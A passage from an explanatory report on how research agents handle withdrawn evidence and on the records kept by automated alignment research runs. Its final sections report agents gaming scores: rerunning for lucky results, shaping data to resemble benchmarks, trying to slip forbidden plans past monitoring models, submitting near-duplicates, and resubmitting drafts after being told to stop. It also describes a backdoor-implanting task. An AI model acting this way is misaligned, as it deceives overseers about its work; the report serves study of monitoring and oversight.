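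and blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35. For example, if the three scores average 0.6 and a mistake has a 50% chance of coming to light, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may go ahead. If the chance is only 20%, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to keep looking or reword the claim.

If strong contrary evidence appears after a commitment, DeepRewind withdraws the commitment and any justification that nothing else uses, and marks the plans and drafts that relied on the commitment as stale. Unlike PACMI, it keeps findings that have independent support, so it would keep C without dataset 1 if the graph recorded the second experiment.

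Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind on two benchmarks of 100 tasks each, which compare a report with a list of reference findings. Across four models, DeepRewind raised the share of those findings that appeared in the reports by an average of 3.6 percentage points. They also tested DeepRewind's parts separately with GPT-4o. The findings column below is for one of the two benchmarks.

| Version | Reference findings in the report | Commitments that later evidence overturned |
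|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| With rollback only | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| With blocking only | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| With both | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Blocking helped more than rollback on both measures. The last column puts rollback at a slight disadvantage, because rollback acts only after a commitment has failed, but the order is the same in the findings column. A claim that the agent never builds on has no dependents to repair, which is another reason to confirm C before anyone writes D.

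### Checking a memory before using it

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the plan. TRACE determines which of its old notes the agent may still act on. It checks notes when the agent is about to use them, whereas PACMI updates them when new evidence arrives.

Some changes are explicit, such as a record that one hotel booking has replaced another, but others are implicit. If the team changes its destination, an old train recommendation is useless even though nobody has withdrawn it. TRACE first scans for events that might have undermined a note, then has a language model judge each pair of event and note. Notes that pass must also be authorised for the returning agent, in date, relevant to the task and traceable to a source. If the surviving notes don't cover the agent's unfinished duties, TRACE starts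 the agent afresh or blocks its return.

TRACE made no consistent difference on a benchmark where the changes were explicit. On a benchmark with implicit changes, it beat the best of five simpler methods by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and used about 2.3 times as many tokens. Another method, CUPMem, which updates its notes as new information comes in, scored 80.6% on a subset of that second benchmark, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

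In a third test, TRACE made at least 92% of the valid information available and rejected at least 98% of the invalid information with every model. Restoring all of an agent's old notes also restored the outdated ones, and wiping its memory lost the valid ones. But better control over what an agent remembers doesn't guarantee better answers. With two of the three models, agents with wiped memories gave more correct answers than agents with TRACE.

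### Missing edges

All these systems can miss a dependency. Abaskohi and colleagues found that rollback could leave a stale conclusion in place when the graph lacked an edge or gave it the wrong type.

A warning about a withdrawn premise is less likely to reach conclusions that are more steps away. If an agent records 90% of its dependencies, omissions are independent, and only one path leads from the premise to a conclusion, the warning has an 81% chance (0.9^2) of getting through two steps and a 59% chance (0.9^5) of getting through five.

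When the recorded dependencies are correct, following the whole chain is worth the small effort. In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave a program the correct dependencies for 64 scenarios in which somebody withdraws a premise. Following the whole chain found exactly the affected steps in all 64 scenarios, while stopping after one link did so in only 13.

He and colleagues also had GPT-4o build a dependency map from plain text. On one benchmark, the result was almost identical to a map built from the benchmark's own structured data. But that text was a numbered list of facts, and research reports are rarely laid out so clearly. It is still safer to record premises as the agent writes, and a scan like TRACE's could then check for omissions before anyone acts on the claim.

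### Claims that support each other

Suppose an agent writes a summary, E, that cites C, and somebody later adds E to C's record as further evidence. When the dataset is withdrawn, C's record still lists E as evidence, and E still cites C. A program that only checks whether each claim has some remaining support would keep both, although nothing outside the loop supports either.

McAllester describes a rule against circular support, under which two beliefs can't each appear among the reasons for the other. A program can enforce the rule by marking every conclusion that depends on the withdrawn dataset as no longer believed, then restoring only those it can derive from premises that haven't been withdrawn.

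Citing versions by their hashes also prevents most loops. If E cites version 1 of C, and a later version of C cites E, the citations form a chain back to the dataset, and the withdrawal can follow it.

### Too many warnings

People will soon learn to ignore a system that flags every claim with any connection to a withdrawn premise. PACMI would flag C even if a second experiment supported it, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that overly broad checks make TRACE discard useful information. All-or-nothing justifications also work poorly for accumulated evidence. If a conclusion averages the results of 40 experiments and one is withdrawn, the average has to be recalculated, but the conclusion usually doesn't have to be retired.

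A better approach is to pass along a request for a check instead of a verdict. When the dataset is withdrawn, C and D both change from "current" to "check due", with a note giving the reason. If dataset 2 is enough to support C, both return to "current". If C fails the check, the team retires it, and then retires D unless D has other support.

### Why retired claims should stay readable

Overwriting old information keeps a memory current but can erase what was true before. Wang and colleagues tested a system that used a language model to rewrite outdated notes, and it answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly. In one case, the system changed a user's profession from accountant to data scientist and could no longer retrieve the earlier one.

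A research team needs that history too. If it trained a model with M while D was current, an investigator will want to see D as it stood then and know why the team believed it. The team may also want to restore C if the dataset's makers publish a corrected version. And if the record of C disappears, another agent could repeat the same experiment with the same contaminated data.

Keeping old claims does create a risk that an agent will use them by mistake. Even with PACMI's adjustments, 34% of the notes it retrieved for questions about the present were outdated or affected by a change. Without the features that preserve old facts, the share fell to 20%, but accuracy on questions about the past fell from 100% to 36%. Keeping retired claims in a separate archive, which agents search only for questions about the past, would probably reduce the risk with less loss of accuracy. Most of the risk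 lies in how the model handles claims after retrieving them. In one of PACMI's three errors, the model had received the premise check's finding that a user had moved from London to San Francisco. Its answer correctly rejected London but didn't mention San Francisco.

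## Do language models notice that evidence has been withdrawn?

Language models often miss retractions and sometimes overreact when told about one. Both errors matter because an agent without recorded dependencies must rely on the model's judgement to catch a failed source.

### How a retraction becomes public

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice, usually with a reason. Some journals put the notice on the paper's own page and add "RETRACTED" to the title, while others publish it as a separate document. The Retraction Watch database collects these notices. Crossref, which registers identifiers for most journal articles, distributes the database as a file anyone can download. The file also lists papers that journals have only corrected or flagged with a concern, so a program has to check the type of each notice.

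The reason for a withdrawal also matters. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tallied the reasons in about 12,700 records and found errors or unreliable results cited in 27%, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. A paper published twice may be sound, but a review that counts both copies gives the result too much weight.

Researchers often miss retraction notices. In a random sample of 397 retracted papers, Gracia found that 53% had at least one new citation a year or more after the retraction. OpenAlex, a free index of research, marked 392 of the 397 as retracted, so the information was easy to find.

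Retracted trials also get into systematic reviews. The VITALITY study, which Chang Xu and others published in *The BMJ* in 2025, found 847 reviews that had included retracted trials in their calculations. When the researchers recalculated 3,902 combined estimates without those trials, the statistical significance changed in 16.0% of them and the direction in 8.4%. Most estimates kept both, but nobody could have known which ones without recalculating them.

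### What chatbots do with retracted papers

*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini in September 2024 on 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and nearly all the others had corrections or published criticism. The model rated each paper's quality 30 times from its title and abstract. None of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 73% of the papers had an average rating between "internationally excellent" and "world leading". Khedkar's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that Thelwall didn't ask about retraction outright because an ordinary user wouldn't.

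The team then took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It gave a positive or partly positive answer 404 times out of 610, about two thirds. Some of those answers may be correct, because a claim can be true even if the paper behind it was bad. But one claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a single forged fossil, and the journal had retracted that paper in 2012. The model was more careful about COVID-19 and never endorsed three claims about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination.

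Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted doesn't help much if the model is offline. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models about 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models said the paper had not been retracted. When they did recognise a retraction, their detailed explanation was usually wrong. They wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of answers about sound papers.

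False alarms were much more common in a test described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of references that included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than anyone else. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly flagged almost 18% of his sound ones. They wrongly flagged only about 4.5% of papers by other people called J. Boldt, so they may have judged his papers partly by his reputation.

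### Does live search help?

Search lets a model find a retraction notice, but the model still has to look for it and report it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, most of them medical. Each tool had to give an overview of the topic, list relevant papers, summarise the retracted one, say whether it was retracted and explain why.

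ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for 8 of the 15 papers, followed by Claude with 7 and Perplexity, a search-based tool, with 5. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are tools for researchers, did not get all five right for any paper. SciSpace included the retracted paper in its overviews without a warning in 8 of 15 cases. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several research tools rely on databases that are slow to record retractions. The scoring was strict, since calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong, and paid versions might have done better.

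The study didn't run the same model with search on and off, so it can't isolate the effect of search. Its results also aren't comparable with Thelwall's 12% to 18% for offline models, because the papers, questions and models all differ. It does show that web access in mid-2025 was not enough to ensure that models noticed withdrawn evidence.

A more reliable method is to have a program compare every reference with the Retraction Watch file. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for research agents based on such a check:

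score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning ÷ all citations used as support)

An agent that cites 20 papers as support, one of them retracted, would score 0.95, even though its whole conclusion might depend on the retracted paper. The score is therefore better for comparing agents than for deciding whether to trust a report.

When the prompt states a text's status, larger models use that information. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages from EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. Gracia co-founded a company that sells knowledge tools, and a single AI model did most of the reading and judging,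 but neither fact easily explains so large a gap.

However, the label in that test almost revealed the answer. A retraction notice is less helpful because it identifies the withdrawn evidence but not which conclusions still follow from the remaining evidence.

### When nobody announces the change

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a new fact has undermined an old one when nobody points it out. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. An assistant that then suggests a cycling route has failed to connect the two facts it was given.

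The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, both statements concern the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, as with the broken leg, a change in one thing undermines a belief about another. Each scenario comes with a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, a question that assumes it does, and a request for practical help that depends on the new fact. The table shows scores averaged over both kinds of scenario.

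| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Practical help | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

The second column is the most worrying for research. Gemini usually recognised that a fact was out of date when asked, but usually accepted the same fact when the question assumed it. An agent that reads "since M reduces sycophancy, plan a larger trial" faces much the same problem as an assistant asked to plan bicycle maintenance for someone with a broken leg.

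Some of the scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, although a holiday would explain the scorpion just as well. But the models also scored badly when the conflict was direct.

An outdated fact can mislead a model even when the prompt also contains the current one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two Qwen models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replaced lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated fact cut accuracy to 44.6% for one model and 87.8% for the other. The current "facts" were often false in the real world, such as Thomas Kyd being the author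 of *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the models' prior knowledge may have contributed to the errors as much as the outdated statements did.

### When the notice is explicit

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, November 2026) tested the case closest to a research retraction, in which someone tells the model exactly which piece of support to discard and the model has to work out whether its conclusion still stands.

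In the simplest task, the model must pick the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still right, because B has the highest score. In the other version, someone else has the highest score, so the answer should change.

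Park and colleagues ran this test and three established ones on ten open-weight models. bAbI requires keeping track of people and objects in short stories, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require drawing logical conclusions from written facts and rules. The models first answered directly, and in a second condition gave a brief reason before their final answer.

| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Answer should stand: direct | Answer should stand: brief reasoning | Answer should change: direct | Answer should change: brief reasoning |
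|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On the candidate task, the models dropped a correct answer more than half the time. The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks, because a model can reach it with a bad rule. A model that treats a candidate's loss of priority as a disqualification and picks the best of the others will be right whenever the answer should change but wrong whenever it should stand. Park and colleagues found this reasoning in some of the written explanations. It confuses no longer having a reason to believe something with having a reason to reject it, a mistake de Kleer warned about in the 1980s.

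Accuracy also varied widely around the average, both between models and between datasets. When the answer should stay the same, Llama-3.1-8B was right 91.1% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1%, which is worse than guessing among three candidates. The smaller Qwen3-4B did better than Qwen3-14B, at 29.2%. On bAbI, by contrast, the models did worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. Results on FOLIO and ProofWriter are harder to interpret, because the models often had the wrong answer before any evidence was withdrawn.

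Brief reasoning was the easiest improvement. When the answer should stand, it raised accuracy by 13 to 28 points, depending on the task, though a quarter of the answers on the candidate task were still wrong. Instructions helped much less. In tests on five of the models, telling them to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy in these cases by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for telling them to be accurate.

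Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) had the largest effect. On answers that should stand, it added an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points when models were trained and tested on the same task. But models trained on the candidate task gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks, and Llama lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general habit of checking the remaining evidence.

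### Two opposite errors

A model can keep a conclusion after its supporting evidence is withdrawn, or drop one that other evidence still supports. *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) calls the first error "inertia" and uses "over-flip" for changing an answer after an irrelevant edit to the evidence.

Dhanda found that models mostly erred by keeping answers they should have changed. Qwen3-4B kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where it had started out right and should have changed, and it never changed one unnecessarily. When an edit removed the support for a conclusion, the model failed every time. Dhanda's test had only 20 cases for that model, but Park and colleagues' much larger test found the same tendency on ProofWriter, the source of Dhanda's support-removal cases. There, Qwen3-4B was right 49.0% of the time when the answer should stand and only 15.4% when it should change. But on the candidate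 task, the same model got every change right and abandoned most of the answers it should have kept.

So the same model can make either error, depending on the task. A simple correction, such as telling an agent to be more willing to change its mind, won't work because it would help on one task and do harm on another. A test with only one kind of case can also be badly misleading, because a model that always drops its conclusion would get a perfect score on a test where every conclusion should be dropped.

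An agent could wrongly keep or wrongly drop claim C, the invented finding that method M reduces sycophancy. If it keeps C after its only supporting dataset is withdrawn, it may recommend M for a larger model on no evidence. If it drops C even though a second dataset is intact, it may have to repeat work to rediscover a sound finding. Wrongly keeping a claim is often the worse mistake, but an agent that too quickly discards a claim that a drug damages the liver could get somebody hurt.

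### Would a frontier model do better?

Leading systems probably notice withdrawn evidence more reliably than the models tested so far, but the published tests don't establish by how much. Park and colleagues' models are small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Dhanda's are no larger than about 4 billion. A sentence or so of reasoning raised the score on the candidate task from 46.7% to 74.5%, so leading systems, which now reason at length before they answer, would very likely do well on that task.

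Of the tests discussed here, STALE comes closest to testing frontier models, but the best commercial models it covers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026. Their successors are much stronger, so 55.2% shouldn't be taken as the current limit. But general ability didn't predict scores well even among the models tested. GPT-5.4 scored half as much as Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that can run on a single powerful machine. A team should test a newer model on both kinds of case, using the team's own records, before relying on it.

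### Leave it to the model, or keep books?

A model given a list of dependencies may still fail to apply it. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) gave three small open models a set of planned actions, the premises behind each one and a notice whenever a premise failed. The models had to suspend only the affected actions and resume them after a repair. Across 350 scenarios and three styles of prompt, they suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have, and never correctly resumed one. A short program can follow the same rules without error, as the benchmark's own answer key does.

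Explicit records also let an agent undo a mistake. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that records a client's budget as $30,000, then as $50,000, and then learns that the second figure was an error. The system stores a link showing which value replaced which, so it can restore the $30,000. In the paper's tests, it recovered the earlier value every time. A memory that overwrites old values never did, and could not have, because the earlier value no longer existed, but many agents have memories that work this way.

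CUPMem, a record-keeping system that Chao and colleagues built, marks old facts as stale when new ones arrive. It raised GPT-4o-mini, a weak model, from 8.7% to 68.0% on STALE, above Gemini 3.1 Pro. CUPMem still uses a model to decide what is stale. It also scored well below Gemini on practical help, so marking a fact as stale didn't ensure that the answer took the change into account.

Fixed rules have the opposite weakness of leaving more cases undecided. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a program that settles conflicts between agents' notes without a model. Compared with always keeping the latest note, the program cut wrong overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it decided fewer cases. That trade-off suits research claims, because an undecided claim can wait for a person or a stronger check.

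Software should track the status of evidence, and a model should judge what the evidence supports. For C, a program would watch for notices about the cited paper and the dataset. When one appeared, it would mark C and any conclusions that depend on it "check due". It would then give a model the surviving evidence in a fresh prompt, without the withdrawn premise or the old conclusion, and ask what that evidence supports.

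None of these studies tested that last step, but it avoids the situation in which Park and colleagues' models failed. The models had no trouble choosing a candidate from a clean set of facts, but they made mistakes when the discarded fact was still in the conversation and they had to reason without using it.

Bookkeeping can't detect a change that nobody announces or a dependency that nobody records, such as the link between a broken leg and a commute. A model that reads new results and looks for older claims they might undermine is still useful in these cases, even if it misses many.

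## What records do automated alignment runs keep, and what did they reveal?

Automated alignment runs keep good records of what each agent tried, but much weaker records of which findings are still reliable. An automated alignment researcher is a research agent that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar agents, has published its findings from reviewing its own logs.

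### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small open models. The agents worked on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. A team of five automated alignment researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, so most teams could try more than a hundred. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

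Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 40%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1)^(1/3), or about 25%, compared with an ordinary average of 30%. If any one benchmark didn't improve, the overall score was zero, so an agent couldn't win by improving only one benchmark.

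### From proposal to leaderboard

The record of each method grew in six steps:

1. The agent wrote a mini-paper that explained the method, why it should work, and what data and settings it would use, with at least five references. The mini-paper contained no results, because training hadn't started.
2. The system froze the mini-paper under a permanent identifier and later attached the same text, word for word, to the result.
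3. Two monitoring models read the code. One rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. The other rejected methods whose code differed materially from the mini-paper, or whose mini-paper left out something a reader would need to reproduce the run.
4. Approval applied only to that exact code. If the agent edited the code, it needed a new approval, and the evaluator refused to score anything unapproved.
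5. The agent trained the model and handed it to a separate evaluator, which returned only overall numbers. A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, sat under a user account they couldn't read.
6. The result went to a shared forum with a snapshot of the code, and a leaderboard ranked it. The other agents could read it and build on it.

Here a monitor compared the code with the mini-paper before the experiment ran. It was checking for the most common fault that Google's audit found in research agents, at a stage when the fault was still easy to fix.

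A frozen mini-paper is a limited kind of preregistration because it fixes the method but doesn't include a predicted result. The evaluator's fixed scoring rule partly makes up for the missing prediction. But an agent writing its 150th proposal could read the scores of earlier ones, and freezing the text doesn't remove any influence they had. Chen and colleagues also don't mention an outside timestamp, so the identifier is more useful for guarding against an agent that rewrites its story than for convincing a sceptic outside Anthropic.

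The mini-paper is also only a description of the run. To examine whether more training data led to better scores, Chen and colleagues took the size of each dataset from the mini-papers. They found a figure for 1,449 of the 1,601 methods, and they warn that the reported sizes may differ from what the code loaded. The training program could have recorded the true size and a hash of the data automatically.

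### The results, and the best of 150

For each failure, the table gives the best score that passed a check on the model's general abilities, along with the number of methods shown for that run. These counts add up to 1,660, 59 more than the total of 1,601.

| Alignment failure | Methods | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 44 | 96% |
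| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% |

The top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They did better in almost every comparison under Petri, an audit in which an AI model invents scenarios and tests the trained model in conversation. These results are good evidence that the methods change behaviour beyond the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

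The exact percentages are less reliable. Chen and colleagues warn that each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and luck moved each score by a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be, on average, about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner would look about 8 points better than it is. Real methods differ in quality, which usually reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

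Petri scores, where lower is safer, offer a partial check because nobody used them to pick the winners in the main experiments. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard.

| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
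| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than a mid-ranked one, and the method near the bottom made the model worse despite its positive score. Chen and colleagues treat this as an open question because they audited only four methods for each failure. But the results suggest that the leaderboard is better for separating useful methods from useless ones than for finding the best method.

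They also write that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" because it never sees the test questions, but their own appendix casts doubt on this. When they scored one team on a single prompt injection benchmark, the team's winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Hiding the questions stops an agent from memorising them, but the agent still learns something each time it gets a score. The main experiments reduced this problem by using several benchmarks at once.

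### How a caveat got lost

The check on general abilities was weak. It rejected a method only if the trained model scored clearly below the original, and with so few test questions, only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points counted. All ten winning methods made their models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues explain in an appendix that the check rules out a collapse in abilities but doesn't show that they are unchanged.

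The shorter accounts give a more favorable picture. In the abstract of their August paper, Chen and colleagues described the methods as "preserving general capability", and Anthropic's summary stated that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". A later version of the paper, more cautiously titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), changed the wording to "largely preserving". An agent that had recorded the August wording as a claim would now be citing a stronger claim than the paper makes.

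Anthropic's chart for deception shows automated researchers closing 85% of the gap and human researchers closing 20%, but the first figure is for the agents' best method, averaged over several runs, and the second is the average of six people's proposals. When Anthropic compares the best result from each group, it puts the agents' lead at 20%. The people also had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

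In an experiment closer to a real product, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, starting from an early checkpoint saved before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the 65% has the same upward bias as the other winning scores.

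### What the monitors caught

After the runs, a monitoring system read the agents' full transcripts, including their reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had rerun the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In most of the other cases, the agent tried to make its training data resemble a benchmark or to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer. One flagged method, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported result.

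Rerunning an experiment is normally good practice, but the fault here was keeping the best score instead of the average. Because each approval already identifies the exact code, a leaderboard could group identical submissions and rank them by their average score. An agent would then gain nothing by resubmitting the same code, even if no monitor noticed.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not. *RSI-Master* (2026), which describes agents that improve other models, excludes flagged submissions from the accepted results but keeps them in the total, and logs blocked attempts separately. This is sensible because deleting flagged runs would make the search look shorter than it was.

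Rejected submissions can be informative too. In a separate run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the system rejected it because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission got 21.6. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusal. If the team hadn't set a limit on refusals in advance, it would presumably have reported 48.0 as the best result, and nothing in the record would have contradicted it.

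### The earlier weak-to-strong study

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a different problem, weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. This setup stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

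Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents took another five days, or 800 hours of combined work, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, tasks the agents hadn't worked on. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

One of the agents' methods produced no significant improvement when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes it as one that had scored 0.78. If the paper is right, nobody has tested the 0.97 method at production scale. Giving each method an identifier and citing it in both documents would have shown which one was tested.

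The agents' logs were stored outside the workspaces where they ran code, so the agents couldn't delete them by accident. Wen and colleagues value these logs partly because they include every dead end, while scientists usually publish only what worked. The scoring system was less well protected. Agents could request as many scores as they liked, so they could in effect use the final test to choose between methods. Some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest. Others found patterns in the data that revealed answers without the weak teacher's help.

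None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extreme, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues concluded that people should test such methods on entirely separate datasets, and the August study largely follows that advice with its held-out benchmarks and Petri audits.

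### Arcadia Impact's three case studies

*Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a typical Arcadia Impact run, in which four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred findings. Each finding includes a hypothesis and a result. A hidden test scores every finding, and a leaderboard ranks them.

The team's most useful tool for studying these runs is the check-in. During or after a run, the researchers copy an agent's conversation and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without competition. Another model judges how well the agent's stated goal and its behaviour match what the researcher wanted. The agent could lie, and the question about competition is almost a request for a confession, so check-ins are more useful for finding which part of the log to read than as evidence on their own.

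In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, reported that every agent had stayed focused. But the check-ins showed that one agent had abandoned its own experiment to copy a competitor, another had started optimising directly against the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row to take advantage of noise. None of this spoiled the run as a whole. However, a leaderboard that grouped only identical code would not catch near-duplicates, so it would also need a fresh test for its finalists.

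In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, and make the backdoor survive further training. The scoring failed because their first methods already got top marks, so the score couldn't show them what to improve. They designed harder tests of their own and eventually found a method that worked. The write-up suggests that the agents did better because they no longer had a score to optimise, which is plausible but hard to establish from one task.

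The submissions also became harder to read. The title of one late submission included the phrase "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". This may be accurate, but a researcher with two hundred such titles to read will probably skim them or ask an AI model to summarise them. The write-up notes that this is risky because people tend to ask for what they already expect to find.

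A third task went badly. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were absorbing Claude's opinions, and a panel of AI judges scored each draft. The agents soon found that the same text could score 5.75 one time and 3.0 the next. They kept resubmitting the post to try for a higher score, so it had barely changed after about 150 submissions. The researchers asked them to try something new, changed the scoring, and gave them a better draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. The researchers acknowledge that setting the conclusion in advance may have encouraged this, since the agents could have inferred that honest research wasn't the point.

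### What the reruns showed

Arcadia Impact reran two of these tasks, and the agents behaved much the same way. In the backdoor rerun, which had one fewer agent, the agents again decided that the score was useless and built harder tests. The blog-post rerun used a different model, lasted 16 hours instead of 6 and had no human intervention, but the agents still resubmitted identical drafts. They also chose the same main piece of evidence as the original agents, the share of changes to a widely used testing tool that Claude had written.

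Each task had only one rerun, so this is weak evidence about how reproducible such runs are in general. The behavior that recurred in the blog-post task was a bad one.

People can also be too pessimistic about a run. The researcher had written off the blog-post rerun entirely, but the check-ins showed stretches of real research that would have been lost if the whole run had been rejected. After a restart cleared its context, one agent stopped resubmitting and began collecting data from an online forum about alignment, though it went back to chasing its score after losing first place on the leaderboard. Other agents used outside AI models to test their claims.

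### What the records prevented, exposed and missed

Neither group compared runs with and without their main safeguards, so what the records prevented has to be judged mostly from their design.

| Problem | Anthropic's August study | Arcadia Impact's runs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent changes its explanation after seeing the score | The frozen mini-paper prevents it | No safeguard described |
| The code differs from the description | A monitor can reject it before training | No safeguard described |
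| Agents resubmit work for a lucky score | Monitors exposed it afterwards | Logs and check-ins exposed it, but instructions didn't stop it |
| The score misses what the researcher wanted | Held-out tests and audits reduce the risk | Exposed during or after the run |
| People can't follow the work | Mini-papers should help, but nobody tested them on readers | Mostly unsolved |
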